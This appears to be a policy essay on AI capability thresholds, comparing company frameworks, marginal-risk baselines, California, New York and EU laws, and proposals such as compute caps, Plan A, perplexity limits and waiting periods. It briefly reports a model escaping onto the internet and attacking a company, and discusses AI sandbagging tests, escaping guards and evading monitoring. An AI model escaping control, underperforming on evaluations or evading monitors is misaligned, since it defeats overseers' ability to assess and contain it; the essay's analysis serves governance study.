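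Whether an AI is judged to have crossed a threshold can depend on who has the burden of proof, as a dispute about cyberattack shows. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack includes AI that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, without human help. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. One expert suggested that the AI might have to demonstrate a more severe attack to count as Critical, such as taking deep control of a computer's operating system.

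OpenAI had rated the models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High. For a later model, it announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", which is a much easier standard to meet than showing that the model has them. A model that OpenAI thought had a 20% chance of qualifying would meet this standard, even though OpenAI could not say that the model probably had the capabilities. In the notation for counterfactual thresholds, OpenAI would be choosing a low p.

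### If a rival goes first

Like forecasters, the three companies mostly set their thresholds without considering competitors, but they do consider them when deciding how to respond. A competitor's release can therefore change what a company has promised to do about its own model.

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) describes this as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies to release models quickly. To make such a change, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned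 in 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic describes when its competitors' positions would lead it to delay development. If it had, or would soon have, a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. It could end the delay once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models could make strong safety arguments, it would match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor found a better safeguard that cost no more, Anthropic would try hard to match it but would not necessarily delay.

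These commitments don't cover the situation that prompted the rewrite, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover, but it would make that decision at the time.

The first commitment also depends on information a company may not be able to get. Competitors keep some of their best models private, as Anthropic did with Model 2. A company that required clear evidence that nobody else was close would rarely find it, so it would rarely have to wait.

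The November decision might trigger these commitments even though no current model qualifies. They apply if Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and Anthropic may well expect to build one soon, given that it declared the threshold met on the basis of future models.

### Marginal risk

A developer that relaxes a safeguard because a rival has already released a similar model is arguing from marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Marginal risk is counterfactual because it compares the world with the model to the same world without it, so the result depends on what else exists in the world without the model.

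OpenAI measures a model's help with known biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use AI to do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Its example of a baseline for this comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Marginal-risk arguments compare a model with those that rivals have already released.

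The table applies all three to one model, using invented figures for the chance that a particular group could make a known weapon. A company that considers a model dangerous if it at least doubles that chance would get different answers depending on which of the three it used.

| Baseline | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Added risk | At least doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 1% | 10% | 9 points | Yes |
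| Best AI models of 2023 | 3% | 10% | 7 points | Yes |
| Rivals' current models | 9% | 10% | 1 point | No |

The last row contains a real argument for release. If the group can already use a rival's model, withholding this one prevents little harm and gives up whatever good it would do. But every company can make the same argument. If five companies release models in turn and each raises the chance by one percentage point, each can truthfully say that it added very little, even though the chance rises from 9% to 14%. A fixed baseline prevents this because every model is compared with the same 1% or 3%.

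A baseline that includes rivals' models also depends on how well those models are guarded. If a rival's model could help the group but its safeguards block that help, the group's chance of success without the new model is lower than a comparison of abilities suggests. A company that counted the rival's model as freely available would underestimate the risk it was adding.

Anthropic allows marginal-risk arguments but makes them harder to use without scrutiny. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic partly relies on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must compare its AI and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of the decision, the report must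 be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

### What the laws measure

GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the main laws on advanced AI. The laws mostly use measurable quantities to decide which companies and models they cover, and counterfactuals to decide which risks count.

| Law | Measurable part | Counterfactual part |
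|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Ignores risk from information that people could get elsewhere |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| EU AI Act | Presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | None in the compute test, which a developer can rebut |
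| EU Code of Practice | Covers models with systemic risk under the Act | Asks whether a model significantly lowers barriers for attackers |

California lawmakers first tried a counterfactual definition in SB 1047. The original 2024 bill defined a hazardous capability as one that could enable certain harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a later version that September.

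SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, leaves capability thresholds to large developers. They must publish a framework that describes their thresholds and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company's counterfactual wording can therefore become legally binding if the company puts it in that framework.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning roughly that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI that the law regulates. The exclusion applies if a chatbot repeats weapon-making instructions from a public website, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. California's baseline is therefore closer to the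 first row of the table on marginal risk than to the last, and companies can't use one another's releases to reduce the risk that counts under the law.

SB 53 also uses a second counterfactual, for what AI does by itself. The law covers serious harm from an AI's conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Applying this clause doesn't require a prediction, and a court can use familiar categories of crime without deciding whether an AI can have criminal intent.

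Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

Compute is much easier to check than what would happen without a model, but the relation between compute and danger changes as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year, which is below the American threshold but above the European one. After three years it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both.

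The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that line. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that met it one year might not meet it two years later, though it would be just as dangerous to anyone who had not improved their defences.

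The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For weapons and cyberattack, companies must consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for attackers, which means comparing the barriers with and without the model. The Code leaves the choice of baseline to the companies. It also lets a company do less testing if it can show that a new model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, in which case the existing model becomes the baseline.

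The Code has no such category for AI research automation, though it lists it among the capabilities that companies should consider. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with the new laws. The framework has risk tiers for the same four dangers and none specifically for self-improvement. Anthropic likewise handles California's definitions in a separate compliance document. The most elaborate counterfactual thresholds, which cover AI that could replace a company's researchers or double its pace of progress, are still mainly in policies that the companies wrote for themselves and can change.

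## Do these thresholds guide policy well?

A government has to decide on a particular day whether to act, so it needs a threshold it can observe, whereas a forecaster can use one that nobody will ever observe, as long as readers understand it.

A policy trigger is an event or measurement that commits someone to a response. People must be able to observe it, and it must come early enough for the response to help. It should point to a particular action, since officials who learn only that AI has become more dangerous still have to argue about what to do. It should be hard for companies to game. If rival countries are to rely on it, each must be able to check it without trusting the other.

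| Requirement | AI research automation | Self-sufficient AI | Takeover-capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Partly, through uplift and trials | Partly, through robots, factories and jobs | Hardly at all |
| Early enough | Probably | No | Depends on the definition |
| Points to an action | Yes | Weakly | Yes, but a drastic one |
| Hard to game | No | Mostly | No |
| Acceptable to rivals | Only with inspectors inside companies | Mostly | No |

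The research automation threshold does best on timing and action. A company whose AI does most of its research needs to know what that AI is doing and to keep anyone from stealing it, and it can prepare for both in advance. But the company holds nearly all the evidence of whether it has crossed the threshold. It could have a person approve every change so that no work counted as fully automated, and a foreign government would see none of this from outside.

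Self-sufficient AI would need mines, chip factories, power plants and many robots, which are hard to hide or fake. But AI that still needed some people might already have taken over with their help. It is also unclear what a government should do if it learned that AI no longer needed anyone.

The only conclusive test of whether an AI could take over is a takeover, and an AI that planned one would have a reason to do badly on any milder test. Rivals would also have trouble accepting this capability as a trigger for policy, because an AI that endangers everyone else is valuable to whoever controls it. If two countries agreed to stop just short of the threshold, each would be tempted to go a little further.

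### What the thresholds are good for

The thresholds work poorly as triggers, but they have one advantage over the numbers that governments can measure, which is that they describe the danger itself. Many people fear AI that could replace the researchers who are supposed to control it, rather than training that uses 10²⁶ operations.

Counterfactual thresholds also stay meaningful when benchmarks become too easy for models. Anthropic had to remove the problems that its model could reliably solve from one of its tests, but it can keep asking whether it could do without its researchers. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so a ten-point rise on a benchmark could be a small improvement or an enormous one. Cotra's definitions partly avoid this problem because they compare amounts of output, such as months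 of research progress, rather than amounts of ability.

Finally, these thresholds can help people identify what they disagree about. Two officials who disagree about regulating "AGI" may have different systems in mind. If they instead ask when AI could run chip factories without people, they may find, as Cotra and Lee did, that they disagree mainly about robots.

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, makes a similar case for milestones in criticising the idea of takeoff speed. He finds "fast" and "slow" takeoff unclear, and thinks Christiano's definition, based on doublings of world output, is arbitrary because he sees no reason to treat the futures that meet it as a separate group. People also attach other beliefs to the words, such as that in a slow takeoff the public will have noticed the danger, or that it will be easier to give AI the right goals. Larsen would rather people said when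 they expect a milestone, or how far apart they expect two to be. His examples are the automation of coding, of all AI research and of roughly the whole economy, and a thousandfold increase in the energy that civilisation produces.

One critic replied that the names are bad, but that the question of whether progress will be smooth or sudden has divided people in AI safety for about ten years. The critic feared that people would exchange dates instead of trying to understand why they disagree. For governments, I think Larsen has the stronger argument. An official who hears "slow takeoff" may conclude that there is plenty of time, but could compare "18 months from automated coding to automated research" with how long it takes to pass a law. The critic's question still matters, though, because a government can correct its mistakes more easily if AI improves gradually.

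### Where they mislead

Whether AI has crossed one of these thresholds is a matter of judgement. Anthropic declared its twofold threshold met because of what it expected from future models, even though the threshold is stated as a number. If a serious penalty had depended on the answer, the company could have defended the opposite conclusion with much the same evidence. Judgement is also slow. A government might spend months hearing from experts about whether AI had reached parity while the AI continued to improve.

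Leaving rivals out of the definition causes a different problem, because the policy response has to account for them. Suppose the United States promised to pause AI development as soon as a model became takeover-capable, meaning that it could take over if nobody else had powerful AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An official who read only the threshold would not learn whether six months was enough, or whether pausing would hand the lead to someone less careful.

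### How many people does the AI still need?

In her conversation with Lee, Cotra calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone". For policy, she prefers weaker milestones that depend on how many people an AI population would still need and how skilled those people would have to be.

The number of people should fall gradually, which gives a government several chances to act. For example, it could require chip factories and power plants to keep enough trained staff to run without AI. It could also see part of the trend in ordinary employment statistics.

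The skill required of the people an AI population depends on may matter as much as their number. If it depended on a thousand specialists whom nobody could replace for years, those specialists could stop it by refusing to work. If it depended on a million people whose jobs others could learn in a day, they would have less power, because the AI could replace anyone who refused. A trigger based only on the number of people would treat the first situation as more dangerous because it involves fewer people.

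Employment figures could also overstate how many people are needed. A factory may employ 500 people because they make it more profitable, even though it could keep running with 20. If Lee is right that an AI civilisation would need at least millions of people, a trigger set at a thousand might not be met until long after AI had become dangerous in other ways.

### When intervention stops working

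Greenblatt's revised definition, under which an AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions within a few months would come too late, picks out the moment that a government most needs to know about. But a government that waited for it would act just after its actions had stopped working. It has to count backwards:

latest safe start = expected crossing − time to decide − time to act − margin for error

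Suppose the government needs two months to agree on a shutdown and three months to carry it out, and its estimate of when AI will cross the threshold could be off by up to six months either way. It should then start when the crossing seems 11 months away. The actual time left would be between 5 and 17 months, so the government would usually start earlier than it had to. Companies would say it was overreacting, and in most cases they would be partly right.

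To estimate when AI will cross the threshold, the government would have to know what the best unreleased models can do, including any hidden capabilities, and how fast they are improving. To estimate how long a response would take, it would have to know where copies of the model are running, who can switch them off and whether other governments would help.

A government could run an exercise, without assessing any AI, to learn how long its officials take to reach the right people at a data centre and whether those people would obey. The exercise is useful even if the forecast is wrong, because a government that cuts its response time from three months to one can safely wait two months longer.

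Two governments would find it much harder to share such a trigger. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* critically reviews a plan for cooperation between the United States and China, and in the discussion below it, the review's author drew a comparison with nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can detect one too. With AI, the author argued, it would be as if the only sign of a launch were agreement among a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing.

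### Alternatives

Several groups have proposed triggers that depend less on this kind of judgement, or rules that need no trigger at all.

| Proposal | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations* (2025) | Value of AI compared with half the staff, and ability to reach catastrophic capabilities | Four safeguards in place before the thresholds |
| Agreement against premature superintelligence (November 2025) | Training compute and concentrations of chips | A ban on large training runs and monitoring of medium ones |
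| AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026) | AI capabilities, with joint inspection of chips | A shared ceiling, which countries raise together |
| OpenAI's limits (November 2026) | Perplexity, among other measures | A wait at each limit until monitoring is good enough |
| Amodei's waiting periods (November 2026) | Days before a new model helps build the next one | A fixed delay |

### Half the staff

Clymer and colleagues developed their two thresholds at a two-day workshop with 20 participants. AI agents reach Threshold One when a company would lose more productivity by giving up the agents in its software research than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. In the notation for Cotra's definitions, this simplifies to

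Y(½H, A) > Y(H, 0)

The company passes the threshold if half its staff with AI would produce more than its whole staff without it. For example, if the company produces 100 units now, it passes if it would produce 70 with half its staff and AI, and 60 with all its staff but no AI.

This is still a counterfactual, but evaluators can get much closer to testing it than to testing parity. If halving the staff would halve output, AI has to give an uplift of more than 2. If it would reduce output by only 30%, an uplift of 1.43 is enough. Trials can estimate uplift, and real layoffs and resignations give some evidence about how losing staff affects output. The company would also have to say which half it would lay off, because losing the least productive half would reduce output much less.

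The drawback is that the threshold requires less than its name suggests. Clymer and colleagues call it the point at which agents "automate most internal research and engineering", but agents that would get stuck without human help could still meet it if they made the people helping them productive enough.

Threshold Two describes the danger itself. Agents reach it when they can rapidly improve AI, for example within a year, to the point where it could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must be able to do this with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. The workshop didn't propose a metric for this threshold because developers can't be confident that a trend in AI's self-improvement will continue. The compute limit also changes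 over time, since it depends on how much leading developers are using.

Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds serve as deadlines for companies to prepare. Before Threshold One, companies should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their AI, and be able to detect agents misusing computing power. Before Threshold Two, they should be ready to tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks and to protect their software from well-funded attackers and from the AI itself.

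Most of these safeguards take over two years to prepare. If agents reached Threshold One in May 2028, around Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, companies would have had to start preparing before May 2026. With a deadline, no one has to notice the exact moment agents cross the threshold, but someone still has to forecast when that will happen, and the scheme does not require companies to act on the forecast.

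### Counting operations

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI.

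The signatories would have to find the chips rather than agree about what any AI could do. This is easier because AI chips are expensive, come from few suppliers and are useful for frontier training only in the thousands. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

The limits work fairly well together. If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a group with 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rule without attracting much attention, but could not easily break the ban.

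The number of operations used in training doesn't show how efficiently a developer used them, so this limit, like those in the laws, would weaken as algorithms improved. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations and that some of these advanced the frontier, so California's threshold already misses important models.

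Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Inspectors would also make sure that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. This part of the agreement is much harder to verify than the number of chips, and officials would have to judge which research counted as dangerous.

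The choice of 10²⁴ also depends on the counterfactual claim that AI trained below the limit with permitted methods would not become dangerous, however people later used or modified it. The limit's main advantage is that nobody has to evaluate this claim each time a company trains a model, but someone must evaluate it when setting the number and again whenever methods improve.

Deciding when to end the agreement would also take judgement. The conditions might include a consensus on how to make superintelligence safe, a record of solving safety problems over several years and strong controls on misuse. China and the United States could disagree about whether these conditions had been met, even if they agreed about every chip.

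### A ceiling that moves

The AI Futures Project presents AI 2040: Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries first take joint control of new chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect (Alexander, 2026, *Introducing Plan A*). They then let AI improve up to a capabilities ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.

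The ceiling keeps rising until the mid-2030s, when the countries pause with AI at about the level of top human geniuses. They then spend years using these AIs to research how to make stronger AI safe. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who wrote up an interview with Kokotajlo, the pause comes at "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI. Plan A therefore uses a counterfactual threshold to decide when to stop, although it uses chips to check that nobody is cheating.

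Stopping at TED-AI could be too late, because an AI that missed the threshold only because of a weakness like poor vision might still be able to build a much stronger AI. The scenario partly accounts for this by keeping publicly released AIs bad at AI research.

Plan A relies on a second counterfactual, that if these AIs tried to escape, their guards would stop them. This is easier to test than the first, since people and AIs would keep attacking the data centres' defences. AIs from different companies and countries would also watch one another. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a true superintelligence, which is why it matters so much that the countries stop before building one.

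The plan would also work only for a limited time. Countries might abandon the deal, as the United States and Russia did with their arms treaties, and better technology would make dangerous AI easier to train in secret. A covert project using the missing 1.5% of chips could also catch up eventually, although the AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. These risks are a reason not to simply set a very low limit and wait.

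*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it describes how governments would detect a dangerous project but not how they would decide to forbid it. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe and American ones want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. The critique argues that treaties are supposed to replace this sort of contest with a procedure.

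Either country could also respond to a breakdown by disabling the other's computing power, though it would lose its own. The critic worries that the country whose economy relied less on AI might do this to gain an advantage. One of Plan A's authors replied that even loosely structured bargaining, with everyone able to see the research, would be much better than the present race, and invited proposals for a better procedure. I agree with that comparison, but the trigger is still undefined, and a ceiling doesn't limit much if nobody knows who decides whether an AI has reached it.

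Privacy is another serious objection. If AI use reached the plan's caps, about 99.9% of the chips would run AI with no guarantee that companies would delete people's requests. The author replied that the plan would still work with far more private use.

One reader thought Plan A did too little to stop researchers from discovering and publishing a method that would produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what they could publish. A defender pointed out that the plan does try to slow research on algorithms, so that most improvement comes from adding chips. But the world would then have far more chips, so an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms would have a much larger effect. One commenter prefers a variant that restricts the supply of chips and lets research on algorithms continue, and guesses that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

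Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate a 5–20% chance that countries will adopt something like Plan A. Even if countries do, Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

### Limits in units of perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger based on perplexity, which companies could calculate from their own models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, when it learns from a huge amount of data. Companies often report its logarithm, called the loss, which is lower when predictions are better.

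The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, loss on internal code kept out of training fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, at which point models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among.

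Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

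Loss has two advantages. A company can measure it before the later training that makes a model most useful, so it gives an early warning. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

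In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures, comparing loss with the company's index of capability. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but objected that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which companies reward a model for good results. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of the comparison's results.

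| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also worried that companies could change the figure by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that limiting pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable. A shared test would help only as long as nobody trained on it. OpenAI's two essays name no outside body to check the results, while Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside companies.

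A loss of 0.76 does not by itself show how AI compares with people. It seems significant because models with that loss began to solve open problems, but they did so with the later training available at the time. Basing a limit on that loss means assuming that another model with the same loss would be no more dangerous after whatever later training companies invent next. That assumption can fail badly, as it did with GPT-4o and o1.

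Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring the last again requires a comparison with research without AI. Loss can replace some of the judgement in a counterfactual threshold, but Kaplan's list suggests that it can't replace the threshold itself.

### Waiting a fixed time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun a voluntary version with a 14-day wait after each new frontier model (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). It has also delayed pretraining its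 next model by at least six weeks.

This is easy to follow and doesn't require anyone to predict what the new model could do. An inspector could check the company's records to see whether the model worked on its successor during the wait.

The delay is shorter than it looks, because the company can carry on with its previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one, the time lost is

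wait × (1 − 1/1.5)

The company would lose less than five days of research with the new model by waiting 14 days, and 20 to 30 days by waiting 60 to 90. If the new model tripled the speed of research, the company would lose about nine days and 40 to 60 days, respectively. The rule therefore slows research more when AI contributes more to it, without anyone having to measure the contribution.

A legal wait triggered by "much stronger" AI still needs a definition of "much stronger". A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each too minor to count. Lawmakers would then need a measure of capability, which would have the same problems as any other capability measure.

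The choice of 60 days also assumes that testers would find most serious problems in that time and that competitors would not overtake a company while it waits. If a rival were only a month behind and didn't have to wait, a careful company might lose its lead. A national law would solve this among American companies but not between countries.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate Plan A or something stricter.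 If China refused, Lifland thinks the United States should continue as slowly as it could without losing.

Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. After the September essay, Karpf (2026) raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioning whether the industry should police itself at all when Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei's later proposals do include outside testing and government power to block risky training. Those powers matter more than whether the wait is 60 or 90 days, because a wait does little good if testers find a serious problem on the last day and nobody can extend the deadline.
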